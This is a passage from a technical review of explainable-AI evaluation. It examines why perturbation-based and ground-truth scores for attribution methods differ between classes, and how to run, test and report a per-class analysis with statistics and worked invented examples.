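If the classes were equally large and F1 is the average over both, the small difference between those two figures means the network must have recognised nearly every series in one class and only about 45% in the other. That is a strong preference for one class, which Baer and colleagues argued their networks didn't have. But only one network is affected, and the ResNet trained on the same pulses also had higher location scores for class 1 with all three methods.

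### Whether the network uses the planted feature

A location score measures the quality of an explanation only if the network relies on the planted feature. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth: the features that produced the label when the researchers generated the data, and the features that influence the trained model, whether or not it has learned the intended rule. An attribution method is supposed to find the second set, but the planted window belongs to the first.

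*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, argues that comparing an explanation with planted features can measure the explanation's fidelity to the model if the data allow exactly one rationale for the label. The argument is reasonable, since a network can classify such data accurately only by using that rationale.

*AttributionLab* (2023) objects that known correlations between features and labels don't guarantee that a network uses those features. Baer (2026), who was lead author on the two time-series studies, has since described how a network can fail to do so in *xaitimesynth*, a paper on a software package for generating artificial series. The generation process may leave systematic differences in signal statistics between the classes, and a network can then use those differences instead of the planted feature.

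Standardising the series can create such a difference, and the 2025 study standardised every series. In an invented example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a level shift covers 60 of the 150 time points. Before standardisation, the background outside the shift has a mean of 0 in both classes. Standardising then subtracts the mean of the whole series and divides by its standard deviation.

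| Height of the shift | Mean of the series | Standard deviation of the series | Background mean afterwards | Background standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (class 0) | 0.40 | 1.11 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 (class 1) | 0.80 | 1.40 | −0.57 | 0.71 |

The background is now lower and less noisy in class 1. A network could average the 90 background points and classify well over 90% of the series correctly without using the shift. An attribution that highlighted the background would then correctly show what the network uses, but it would have a poor location score. This could explain why ResNet has a high DS but a low location score in class 0 of the trend data. Nobody has tested this, for instance by training a network on the background alone.

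#### Covering the whole window

Even a network that uses the planted feature may use only part of it. For example, it could recognise a level shift from just the two places where the level changes. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their location score assumes a good attribution covers the whole window, and that it may score attributions too low for models that rely on such change points.

Correcting for prevalence doesn't make this problem equal for both classes. Suppose an attribution ranks ten time points at the edges of the window first and orders the remaining 140 at random. The expected location score is about 0.42 for a 30-point window but 0.28 for a 60-point window, because ten points are a smaller share of the longer window. Two equally good explanations of a network that uses only the edges would therefore have expected scores 0.14 apart.

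The dataset of level shifts that differ in length is also the only one in which class 0 has the higher location score, as expected from the example. But the actual scores of 0.09 and 0.01 are far below 0.42 and 0.28, so attention to the edges is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Himmelhuber found that part of a house was usually enough for a graph classifier to recognise it, and proposes replacing the planted house as the ground truth with the most compact pattern that still leads a particular trained network to the correct prediction. Searching for this pattern takes extra work, but the resulting target depends on what the network needs.

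### Planted patterns in graphs

Experiments with graph classifiers show that how well the two kinds of measure agree can depend on the class. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) tests twelve attribution methods on eight network designs. Its location score, called plausibility, compares an explanation with the planted pattern. Its fidelity score combines the change in predicted probability when only the explanation is kept with the change when the explanation is removed.

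In one task, graphs in class 0 contain either a house or a grid, and graphs in class 1 contain both. Combinations of network and explanation method with higher plausibility also had higher fidelity for class 1, but lower fidelity for class 0. In class 0, explanations with high plausibility captured the house or the grid, while those with high fidelity captured part of it and some of the random background graph. Longa and colleagues attribute this to "laziness", their term for a network's reliance on a default class.

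In another of their tasks, the patterns for the two classes are equally complex, which removes the obvious reason for preferring one class. Every graph has one to three houses, one of which is entirely blue in class 0 or entirely green in class 1. The nodes of any other houses are coloured randomly. Each combination of network and method still had high scores for only one class, and that class differed between networks, much as it did between ResNet and InceptionTime on the trend data.

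A planted pattern may not be enough for a network to predict the correct class. In one task, graphs in class 0 have one star (a central node with others attached to it) joined to a random graph, those in class 1 have two, and those in class 2 have three or four. Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks graphs made up only of one, two, three or four stars. All the networks assigned all four graphs to class 2, although their accuracy on ordinary graphs was about 99%. An explanation that found exactly the planted star in a class 0 graph would have had perfect plausibility, even though the networks assigned the star alone to class 2.

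Longa and colleagues publish scores for every class, but their overall rankings use only the best-explained class for each combination of network and method. A method could therefore rank at the top while explaining the other class badly.

Some graph experiments have found close agreement instead. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared a perturbation-type score with ground-truth scores on three datasets and found strong positive rank correlations. The perturbation-type score measures whether an explanation is sufficient and necessary for the prediction, and was meant to rank explanation methods when no ground truth is available. The correlations are good evidence that the two kinds of measure can agree overall, but weaker evidence about individual classes, because two rankings of methods can match even if the scores behind them come mostly from one class.

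### How much the artificial data can settle

The real-data study by Baer and colleagues had suggested that classifiers associate some replacement values with particular classes. In the follow-up, they conclude that class differences also occur outside perturbation tests, because location scores differ between classes too and are calculated without replacement values. On this reading, the attribution methods locate the discriminating feature better in one class than in the other, and perturbation scores are often better for the class in which the methods locate it less well.

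The evidence supports part of this conclusion well, namely that the attributions themselves differ by class and that the difference doesn't depend on one method's formula. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the feature's value, which makes larger features stand out more, and that alone could raise its location scores for class 1 in the amplitude datasets. But plain gradients don't include that multiplication, and their location scores were also higher for class 1 in all eight combinations of network and amplitude dataset.

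The attributions for class 0 could score lower without being worse explanations. If a network detects a large pulse and outputs class 0 by default, its output may depend less on the small pulse in a class 0 series. An accurate attribution should then be less concentrated on that pulse and have a lower location score. The network could also respond differently to zeros in the two classes. Both measures would then show a gap between classes that was not caused by a fault in the attribution method.

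The disagreement between the measures also does not prove that DS is the one at fault. DS depends on how the model behaves on altered inputs, and the location score depends on where the researchers put the feature. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) identify limitations in both approaches and propose a framework that requires neither an ideal explanation nor a test of the model's sensitivity to important inputs.

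A more cautious conclusion is that the study shows that the classes differ in where attributions fall and, separately, in how sensitive the perturbation test is. The reversal between zeros and noise alone establishes the difference in sensitivity. To show that explanations are worse for one class, researchers would also need to know which features each network used.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to obtain that information from the model. They take artificial pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as wings, beak and tail, and turn each bird's outline into a time series of distances from a fixed centre to each point on it. They then remove one part from the picture, recompute the series, and treat the change in the classifier's output as the true importance of that part. Removing the wings, for example, produces the series for a wingless bird, which is a more natural input than a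 series with a block of zeros.

They compared these importances with those from several attribution methods, using an overlap score where 1 is a perfect match. RISE, which estimates importance by masking many random parts of the input, scored highest at 0.522, and KernelSHAP scored lowest at 0.007. The classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.63, but its mistakes don't make the ground truth wrong, because the comparison concerns what the model uses rather than what it ought to use.

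The published results are averages over all 47 kinds of bird, so they don't show whether the overlap differs between classes. Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy. If the wings or the tail alone would be enough for the prediction, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant. For a default class, the measured importance of every part could be close to zero. That would at least be correct if the prediction depends on no particular part, whereas a test with a planted window would still count the window as the right answer.

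## How to carry out a per-class analysis

Real data have no planted features to check attributions against, but sorting the scores from an ordinary perturbation test by class takes little extra work. A few quick checks can then narrow down why one class scores lower than another.

Per-class analysis dates back to at least 2019, when Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested four attribution methods on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They found that every score they computed depended on the class of the image, and left the reasons for future work.

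### Choosing the groups

A researcher first has to decide what "class" means, because the predicted class and the true class differ whenever the model is wrong.

| Grouping | Question it answers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | How do explanations of this prediction score? | Mixes right and wrong predictions |
| True class | How do explanations score for instances that really belong to this class? | Mixes explanations of different classes |
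| Both, with right and wrong predictions apart | Do explanations of mistakes score differently? | Some groups may be very small |

Suppose a test set has 300 recordings of engines whose true class is "sound". The model labels 240 of them "sound" and 60 "faulty", and the explanation scores average 0.05 for the "sound" predictions and 0.40 for the "faulty" ones. The mean score for the true class is (240 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.40) / 300 = 0.12, more than twice the average for the "sound" predictions.

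If the explanations being tested are for the predicted class, it is usually better to group scores mainly by that class, because the perturbation curves then plot its probability. Grouping by true class is more useful for finding out how well explanations work for a particular group of cases, such as patients who have a tumour, including those whose tumour the model missed. In their follow-up study, Baer and colleagues explained the predicted class but grouped the scores by true class. This could matter for InceptionTime on pulses, their one inaccurate network, because the two classes differ whenever the network is wrong.

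A simple solution is to use only correct predictions in the main table and to report the mistakes separately.

### Sampling and recording

Each group should have the same number of instances where possible. Baer and colleagues could draw 300 per class because even the smallest class in their four test sets had about 400. To form equal groups by predicted class, the researcher has to run the classifier on the whole test set before sampling. This takes one run per instance, compared with 50 for a test with 25 steps in each order. If a rare class has too few instances, the researcher can use all of them and report the number of instances beside the score.

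For every instance, it is worth saving the true class, the predicted class and the probabilities of all classes after each step of both runs. Most tests only need the probability of the explained class, but the other probabilities show which class gains when the explained class falls. The test should also replace the same share of the input in every class, because DS depends on where the test stops.

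A per-class analysis should plot the scores within each class as well as report their mean, since a mean of 0.15 could come from a quarter of the instances scoring 0.60 and the rest scoring zero. Tomsett and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, so the confidence intervals around their means were barely visible, but the scores of individual images varied widely. They criticised earlier studies for reporting only the means. Baer and colleagues drew a thin line for each series and a thick line for each class mean on the same chart.

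### Checks that help find the cause

Running the model on fully replaced inputs is the check that needs the least computation. The class it predicts for them is the most likely to have flat scores. A fixed replacement such as zero needs only one run, while local means and noise need one run per instance.

The same runs also give the available drop of each instance. The researcher can average it over each class and count the instances where it is below a threshold such as 0.05. If nearly all instances in a class fall below the threshold, a DS near zero for that class provides little information about the attributions.

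A flip table also shows which class each changed prediction moved to. Its rows are the original predictions, its columns are the predictions after perturbation, and each cell holds a count. The perturbation analysis cards of Schlegel and Keim include a chart of this kind. Separate tables are useful for the end of the MoRF run and the end of the LeRF run. If most changed predictions move to the same class in both, the replacement value probably counts as evidence for that class.

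The meaning of the flips depends on the replacement. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) notes that in heavily altered images, artificial fillings can cause missingness bias, while fillings with natural content, such as pieces of another photograph, push the prediction toward whatever that content shows. With natural fillings, the changes in a flip table may therefore be scattered over many classes even though the replacement values still act as evidence.

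### The random-ranking control

A random ranking shows what the test would measure if the attributions contained no information. The researcher shuffles the features, uses the shuffled list for the MoRF run, and reverses it for the LeRF run.

The reverse of a random order is also a random order. After i steps, each copy has therefore lost i features chosen at random, and the expected probability is the same on both curves. If we call it Rᵢ, then

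expected DS = (1/m) × Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ) = 0

This holds for every class, model and replacement value, as long as both runs use the same perturbation strategy. A single random ranking can still score above or below zero by chance.

Scores that use the MoRF curve alone don't have a common zero point across classes. Let p be the original probability. The average drop for a random ranking is p minus the mean of Rᵢ, which depends on how easily the class's probability falls. Suppose this drop is 0.01 in class 0 and 0.40 in class 1. An attribution method with drops of 0.02 and 0.42 beats the random ranking by only 0.01 in class 0 and 0.02 in class 1, although the raw drops suggest that it explains class 1 far better.

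The frog class in CIFAR-10 may be a real example. Tomsett and colleagues found that frog images generally had better MoRF scores than other classes but worse LeRF scores. We would expect both results if the network's confidence in the frog class drops quickly no matter which pixels a researcher replaces.

Samek et al. and Tomsett et al. plotted their MoRF results relative to a random order, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) normalises deletion and insertion scores in a similar way. For a per-class analysis, the researcher has to subtract each class's own random baseline, because subtracting a single baseline for the whole dataset leaves the differences between classes unchanged.

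DS makes this correction automatically, because it is the sum of two comparisons with the random curve:

DS = (mean LeRF − mean R) + (mean R − mean MoRF)

The random level cancels out. Blücher and colleagues use the same idea in their symmetric relevance gain score, which combines the two orders, and report that it ranked attribution methods consistently across 40 ways of replacing image regions. By contrast, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking was highly sensitive to the replacement value. Cancelling the random level gives all classes the same zero point, but a class with a small available drop can still score only slightly above it.

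Random rankings remain useful with DS. If their mean DS for a class were clearly different from zero, that would suggest a programming error. The random curve also shows whether a class's predictions collapse early or never change. Tomsett and colleagues used 100 random orders per image, but fewer are enough for a class mean because averaging over instances already removes much of the noise.

#### Where the control can mislead

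A random ranking scatters the replaced pixels over the whole image, while attribution methods often rank neighbouring pixels together. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that isolated replaced pixels can themselves damage a prediction, apart from any information they remove. A method may therefore beat or lose to a random ranking partly because of how the replaced pixels are arranged.

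A control with a more realistic shape avoids some of this problem. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. It had the best LeRF scores of all the methods they compared. One can also rank an image's pixels by the attribution map of a different image, which keeps the typical shape but loses the connection to the content. But the expected DS of this control may not be zero if the relevant object is usually in the middle of the image.

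*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends searching for the order that gives the best possible score, as a control to check whether any ranking could have scored well. A simple version tries every remaining feature at each step and replaces the one that lowers the probability most. For a recording divided into 50 blocks, this takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 model runs per instance, which is feasible for perhaps 20 instances per class. If the search also scores near zero, the test is probably insensitive for that class, though a step-by-step search can miss evidence that only matters in combination. A high score doesn't by itself show that the test is sensitive, because the search may have found an order that confuses the model instead of one that removes its evidence.

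### How certain a class mean is

The standard error of a class mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores in the class and n is the number of instances. About 95% of the time, the true mean lies within two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this gives:

| Instances in the class | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval around a mean of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
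| 50 | 0.028 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.063 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.089 | −0.07 to 0.27 |

Studies of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are often at the bottom of this table or below it. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 ImageNet images, or about five per class, and *Back to the Baseline* used just over 2,000, or about two per class. Both samples are large enough for an overall average but too small for a table of class means.

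The lowest class mean is especially unreliable when there are many classes. Suppose all 1,000 classes have a true mean of 0.30 and the researcher tests ten images from each. The lowest of the 1,000 observed means would typically be around 0.10, even though no class is actually worse than another. Noise also inflates the penalty in the class-adjusted score, because an absolute difference can't be negative. Two classes with identical true means and ten instances each would still have an expected penalty of about 0.036.

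The standard error covers only the variation from the choice of instances. The variation between trained networks can be much larger. In the artificial data of Baer and colleagues, which class was flat depended on the network. To claim that a class is difficult in general, a researcher would have to train several networks and treat each as one observation.

#### Bootstrap intervals

The standard error formula works less well when most scores are near zero and a few are very high, as in class 1 of FordB. A bootstrap doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. For a class with 300 scores, the researcher draws 300 at random, allowing repeats, computes their mean, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means form the confidence interval. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.

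The bootstrap also gives intervals for summaries that have no simple formula, such as the penalty or the difference between two attribution methods. To compare methods, the researcher should resample instances and keep all of an instance's scores together, since an instance that is easy for one method may be easy for the others. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias in the lowest class mean. It also works poorly with five instances per class, because five scores contain too little information about rare high scores.

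Intervals are also the right way to decide whether a class is flat. A researcher could decide in advance that a class is flat if its whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A class with 300 instances and an interval from 0.00 to 0.02 would qualify, but a class with ten instances and an interval from −0.10 to 0.14 would not, even though its mean is also close to zero.

#### A permutation test and the share of variance

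A permutation test estimates how often differences between class means as large as the observed ones would occur if class had nothing to do with the scores. The researcher computes a measure of difference, such as the variance of the class means, then shuffles the class labels over the instances and computes it again. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least as large a difference) / 10,001

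Sampling equal numbers from each class makes the test more reliable, because unequal group sizes combined with unequal spreads can produce a low p-value even when the means are the same.

A low p-value shows that the classes differ, but not by how much. With 300 instances per class and a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.05 is already about three standard errors wide. The share of variance between classes is a better measure of size:

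share = Σ n_c (M_c − M)² / Σ (x − M)²

Here x is the score of one instance, M_c is the mean score of class c, n_c is the number of instances in that class, and M is the mean score over all instances. The numerator sums over classes and the denominator over instances. For two equally large classes with means of 0 and 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class, the share is 0.36, so class accounts for 36% of the variation in scores. If the share is low, most of the variation lies within classes, and something other than class may separate the high scores from the low ones.

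This share is also too high in small samples. If class makes no difference, the expected share is about (C − 1)/(N − 1) for C classes and N instances. It is a negligible 0.002 for two classes of 300 instances each, but 0.10 for 1,000 classes of ten and 0.50 for 1,000 classes of two. The average share over the shuffled data is the right baseline for comparison.

#### Testing many classes

A researcher may also want to know which classes differ from the rest. If no class does, testing 1,000 of them at the 5% level would still flag about 50. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each class would need a p-value below 0.00005. This threshold could miss many real differences, and 10,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value that low.

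The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no higher than 0.05 × k/1,000, where k is its position in the list. The researcher then flags that class and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged classes should be false alarms, which is usually acceptable for deciding which classes to examine more closely. For the 21 pairs of classes in ElectricDevices, Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0024 would be easy enough to meet with 300 instances per class.

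### Comparing rankings of attribution methods

A gap between classes is less of a problem for choosing a method if the same method does best in every class. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the ranking in one class matches the overall ranking. If there are no ties among k methods, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (k(k² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose one class has the same ranking of five methods as the whole dataset, except that the best and worst methods have swapped places. Each has a d of 4, so Σ d² is 32 and ρ is 1 − 192/120 = −0.6.

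With only five methods, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. In a class where the methods score about the same, the ranking may be almost entirely noise, so it makes sense to bootstrap the correlation too, or at least to print the score differences beside the ranks.

Tomsett and colleagues looked at rankings image by image, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

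An α of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on every image, and 0 means the rankings look random. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which uses the same measure, explains that a ranking shared by most test images will probably hold for new images. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector.

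They computed α over all classes together. Computing it within each class as well would show whether class explains the disagreement. If α is low overall but high within every class, the best method depends on the class. If it is just as low within the classes, the best method varies from image to image, and a table of class means would not help much in choosing a method.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network sorts engine recordings into "sound", "worn bearing" and "loose belt". A researcher takes 300 correctly classified recordings from each class and tests attribution methods X and Y. One perturbation strategy replaces time points with zeros. The other uses Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the recording, which the researcher has not standardised. The mean DS values are:

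| Class | X, zeros | Y, zeros | X, noise | Y, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worn bearing | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Loose belt | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Judged by the averages, X is the better method and zeros are the better replacement. With zeros, however, X does better than Y only on loose belts, and Y leads by 0.09 on worn bearings. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for both methods, the standard error of that difference is about 0.016, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard deviations for method X with zeros are 0.01 for sound engines and 0.20 for the two faults, about 61% of the variance in its scores lies between classes.

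The researcher then feeds the fully replaced recordings to the network. The original probability averages 0.97 in every class.

| Class | Probability after zeros | Available drop | Probability after noise | Available drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Worn bearing | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Loose belt | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

Sound engines have almost no available drop under either strategy. In the flip table for method X and zeros, 442 of the 600 faulty recordings have changed class by the end of the MoRF run, 438 of them to "sound", while all 300 sound recordings have kept their label. Both results suggest that "sound" is the default class, so neither method's score for it means much.

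The probability for worn bearings stays flat only when the signal is replaced with noise. In this example, a worn bearing makes the recording louder, and noise with the same standard deviation is just as loud. The network still detects the loudness after the original signal is gone, so the probability stays at 0.91 and the scores are low because of the replacement value.

On loose belts, Y is flat under both strategies, even though the available drop is large and X scores well. Y's attributions seem to contain almost no usable information about loose belts. The MoRF curve alone would not have shown this. With zeros, Y's average drop is 0.26 for loose belts and 0.01 for sound engines, which makes Y appear to work well on belts, but a random ranking gives 0.25 for the same loose-belt recordings.

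The researcher can therefore recommend X for loose belts and Y for worn bearings, and has no basis for recommending either for sound engines.

### From pattern to diagnosis

Real results are seldom this clear, and each diagnosis has an alternative explanation.

| Pattern in one class | Likely diagnosis | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat under all methods and strategies, and the model predicts this class for fully replaced inputs | The test is insensitive for this class | A better attribution method might have found evidence that all the tested ones missed |
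| Flat under all methods and strategies, but with a large available drop | The evidence is redundant or spread out, or predictions collapse immediately | The tested methods may share a weakness |
| Flat under one strategy only | The replacement value favours this class | The other strategy may affect the prediction only because the altered inputs are unfamiliar |
| Flat for one method only | The attributions are weak | The other methods may have an advantage in this particular test |

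Agreement between methods is less convincing when the methods are similar. Four of the five methods that Baer and colleagues tested on real data use gradients, so they could all fail on the same class for the same reason. Since even a default class can have a positive DS, a flat score doesn't entirely rule out faulty attributions. Searching for a best order is the most direct check in both cases.

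When a class's curve is flat under one strategy for replacing features but falls under another, the fall may come from damage to the input, so a higher score is not enough reason to trust the second strategy. A random ranking of the features helps to check this, because its curve also falls steeply if replacing almost any features disrupts the prediction. A steep random curve doesn't prove that damage is the cause, however, since the evidence for the class might have been spread over the whole input and lost as features were replaced.

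A weak attribution looks like the safest diagnosis, since another method has achieved a high score. But that method may have scored higher because it resembles the test. For example, feature occlusion with zeros ranks time points by the effect of replacing them with zeros, so it has an advantage in a test that does the same. The diagnosis is more convincing if the gap between the methods persists when the test uses a different strategy, as it does for loose belts.

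Negative attribution scores can also distort a per-class comparison. Some methods give negative scores to features that count against the prediction, and a LeRF run replaces those features first. Tomsett and colleagues found that two such methods did worse than a random ranking in the LeRF order. For 59% of the test images, the network was more than 99% confident in its prediction. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods had better LeRF scores than random. A class that the network recognises with unusually high confidence could therefore score poorly with these methods but not with others. Comparing instances with similar original probabilities would show whether confidence explains the gap.

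None of these checks shows whether an attribution found the features that distinguish the classes in the data, which would take a location score.

### What to report

For a dataset with a few classes, a paper can report the mean, interval and number of instances for every class, along with the available drop. With hundreds of classes, the full table can go in a data file, and the paper can show the distribution of class means and the worst-scoring classes. Readers also need to know which class the explanations were for, how the researcher grouped the scores, where the test stopped and how many networks it covered. Publishing the score of every instance would let others regroup the results.

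A paper should also report the class scores for every perturbation strategy the researcher tried. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly change its outcome, so someone could choose settings that favour a particular method. It proposes ranking methods across many settings, which makes this harder, but averaging over settings can hide a flat class just as averaging over instances does.

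Recent proposals for standard reporting don't include a breakdown by class. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers random seeds, variance estimates and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. In one of their example entries, for an ImageNet classifier, the faithfulness result is a single insertion score of 0.74.

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a form for papers that introduce a new way of scoring explanations. It has fields for assumptions, known failure cases and ways to get a high score without a better explanation. In their completed example for the deletion score, they list correlated features as a failure case and warn about unnatural inputs, but don't mention differences between classes. Researchers could enter such differences in the existing field for known failure cases.

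*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. Its four criteria are consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Comparing classes is not a criterion, but the framework calls for a description of cases in which an explanation method fails or underperforms. For a device that separates healthy scans from diseased ones, a flat score for the healthy class would belong in that description.

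The extra reporting can be as short as one line, such as this one for method X in the worked example: "DS with zero replacement, 300 correct predictions per class: sound 0.01, worn bearing 0.47, loose belt 0.42; available drops 0.02, 0.94 and 0.95."

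## Perturbations that test every class

When one class barely responds to a perturbation test, researchers can change the replacement values, the scoring or even the model. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that the outcome can vary with the replacement values, regions or order of removal. Changing the settings may therefore make the class respond, but it may also just raise the scores.

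### Averaging over several strategies

The simplest change is to repeat the test with several perturbation strategies and average the scores. In this invented example, strategy A affects only class 1 and strategy B affects almost nothing.

| Strategy | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average DS | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A and B averaged | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

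Averaging nearly halves the gap that strategy A produced, but only by lowering the score of class 1, and the test still gives no information about class 0.

The same would happen on FordB with InceptionTime and feature occlusion. Averaging Baer and colleagues' scores over all six named strategies gives class means of about 0.01 and 0.14. The gap between the classes is 0.13, down from 0.31 under Gaussian noise alone, although class 0 does slightly worse.

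Averaging helps when different strategies are weak on different classes. On the artificial trends that differ in length, feature occlusion on InceptionTime scored higher for class 1 with zeros and for class 0 with noise. Averaged over the two replacements, the class means are almost equal and clearly positive, at 0.18 and 0.17. On the trends that differ in amplitude, Integrated Gradients on ResNet scored near zero for class 1 under both replacements, so averaging still leaves means of 0.42 for class 0 and 0.02 for class 1.

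### Choosing a strategy for each instance

Baer and colleagues propose, but did not test, using several perturbation strategies per instance, aimed at different class predictions. One way is to perturb the whole instance with each candidate strategy, run the model on each result, and keep the strategy that gives the explained class the lowest probability. The ordinary test then uses that strategy for both the MoRF and LeRF runs.

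This removes the trade-off between classes that any single fixed replacement value creates. In the earlier example, where the model assigns an all-zero series to class 0, the available drop for class 0 was only 0.02. Suppose the same model gives an all-ones series a 0.05 probability of being class 0. Using ones for class 0 and zeros for class 1 raises the available drop for class 0 to 0.94 and leaves it at 0.96 for class 1.

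Researchers have to choose the perturbation strategy before scoring and apply the same choice to every attribution method. Otherwise they could pick the strategy that makes a favourite method look best. A random ranking still has an expected DS of zero.

A more serious difficulty is that the chosen value may change the prediction by adding evidence for the other class. If class 0 is a pure default, the prediction changes only once the altered points look enough like class 1. DS then measures where such a change has the most effect. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from the evidence already in the input, so a low score would not show that an attribution method designed to score that evidence is wrong. With more than two classes, the result could also depend on which other class the replacement favours.

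### Prototypes of a class

Replacing values with those from a prototype, a typical example of a class, is less arbitrary than replacing them with a constant. In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (2024), Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa made prototypes for normal and abnormal heartbeats. They stretched the recordings of each class in time so that matching parts lined up, then averaged them.

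Their method doesn't copy the prototype into the recording. It adds noise that is larger where both the attribution score and the prototype are large:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ± α × aᵢ × rᵢ

Here aᵢ is the rescaled attribution score at time point i, rᵢ is the prototype's value there, and α sets the strength of the noise. The sign is random at every point, so the noise doesn't move a heartbeat steadily toward the other class, even when the prototype comes from that class.

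Mozolewski and colleagues increased α step by step and measured the average loss of accuracy. They compared LIME, SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) and an autoencoder's errors in reproducing each heartbeat. The table shows the loss for SHAP; a larger loss means a better explanation.

| Source of rᵢ | Abnormal heartbeats | Normal heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| The recording itself | 0.409 | 0.398 |
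| Prototype of the same class | 0.431 | 0.403 |
| Prototype of the other class | 0.338 | 0.461 |

The prototype of the other class gave the largest difference between the two columns. But Mozolewski and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between classes, because they did not calibrate the strength of the noise. They wanted noise that separates the three explanation methods well, and by their measure the abnormal prototype did this best for both kinds of heartbeat.

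Replacing values with the actual values of the other class's prototype would be closer to what Baer and colleagues have in mind. The run would end at a series that the model should assign to the other class, so both classes would probably have a large available drop. This would work less well for engine noise, where swings in different recordings can cancel out when averaged and leave a nearly flat prototype. Using a real recording from the other class would avoid that problem, but the score would depend on which recording the researcher picked, so the test would need several.

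### Several strategies and several classifiers

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) presents AMEE, a framework that combines four perturbation strategies with up to five classifiers. Two strategies replace a time point with the dataset's mean at that point or with noise around that mean. The other two use the mean over all time points or noise around it. The classifiers, called referees, work in very different ways and must be reasonably accurate.

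For each pair of strategy and classifier, AMEE replaces more and more of the highest-ranked time points and computes the area under the accuracy curve. It rescales the areas so that the best explanation method gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then averages over all pairs. It rescales these averages again and subtracts them from 1 to get the "explanation power", so higher is better.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the framework on artificial data in which they knew the relevant time points. On the hardest of ten datasets, an explanation that marked exactly those points ranked only sixth when they used either of the two strategies based on single time points by itself. It rose to first place as they added the other strategies. On real recordings of jumps, a random explanation ranked best when a ResNet with 92% accuracy was the only classifier used to evaluate the explanations. Adding other classifiers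 reduced this error.

These are good reasons not to rely on a single strategy or classifier, but the framework measures accuracy over the whole test set. Suppose a classifier is perfect on a test set with two equally large classes, but predicts class 0 for every fully replaced series. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and class 1 accounts for the entire loss. Computing the accuracy curve separately for each true class would show this without extra runs.

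The rescaling can also give too much weight to a strategy that hardly affects the classifier. If three explanations have areas of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 under one strategy and 0.890, 0.895 and 0.900 under another, both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the second strategy counts as much as the first.

Using several classifiers also changes what the test measures, because an explanation taken from one model can score well by marking patterns that other models use. Combining networks can also hide flat classes, as it did in the artificial trend data.

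### The Consistency-Magnitude-Index

Šimić and colleagues give unsuitable strategies less weight. Their Consistency-Magnitude-Index (CMI) combines the size of the scores with how often they are positive. The size comes from the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), which for n steps is

DDS = Σ (LeRFᵢ − MoRFᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

divided by its highest possible value. With 20 steps, a difference at step 1 has a weight of 1 and the same difference at step 11 has a weight of 0.125. The second part is the Perturbation Effect Size (PES), the share of instances with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one. If the mean DDS and PES have the same sign, the index is their harmonic mean, ignoring the sign:

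CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|)

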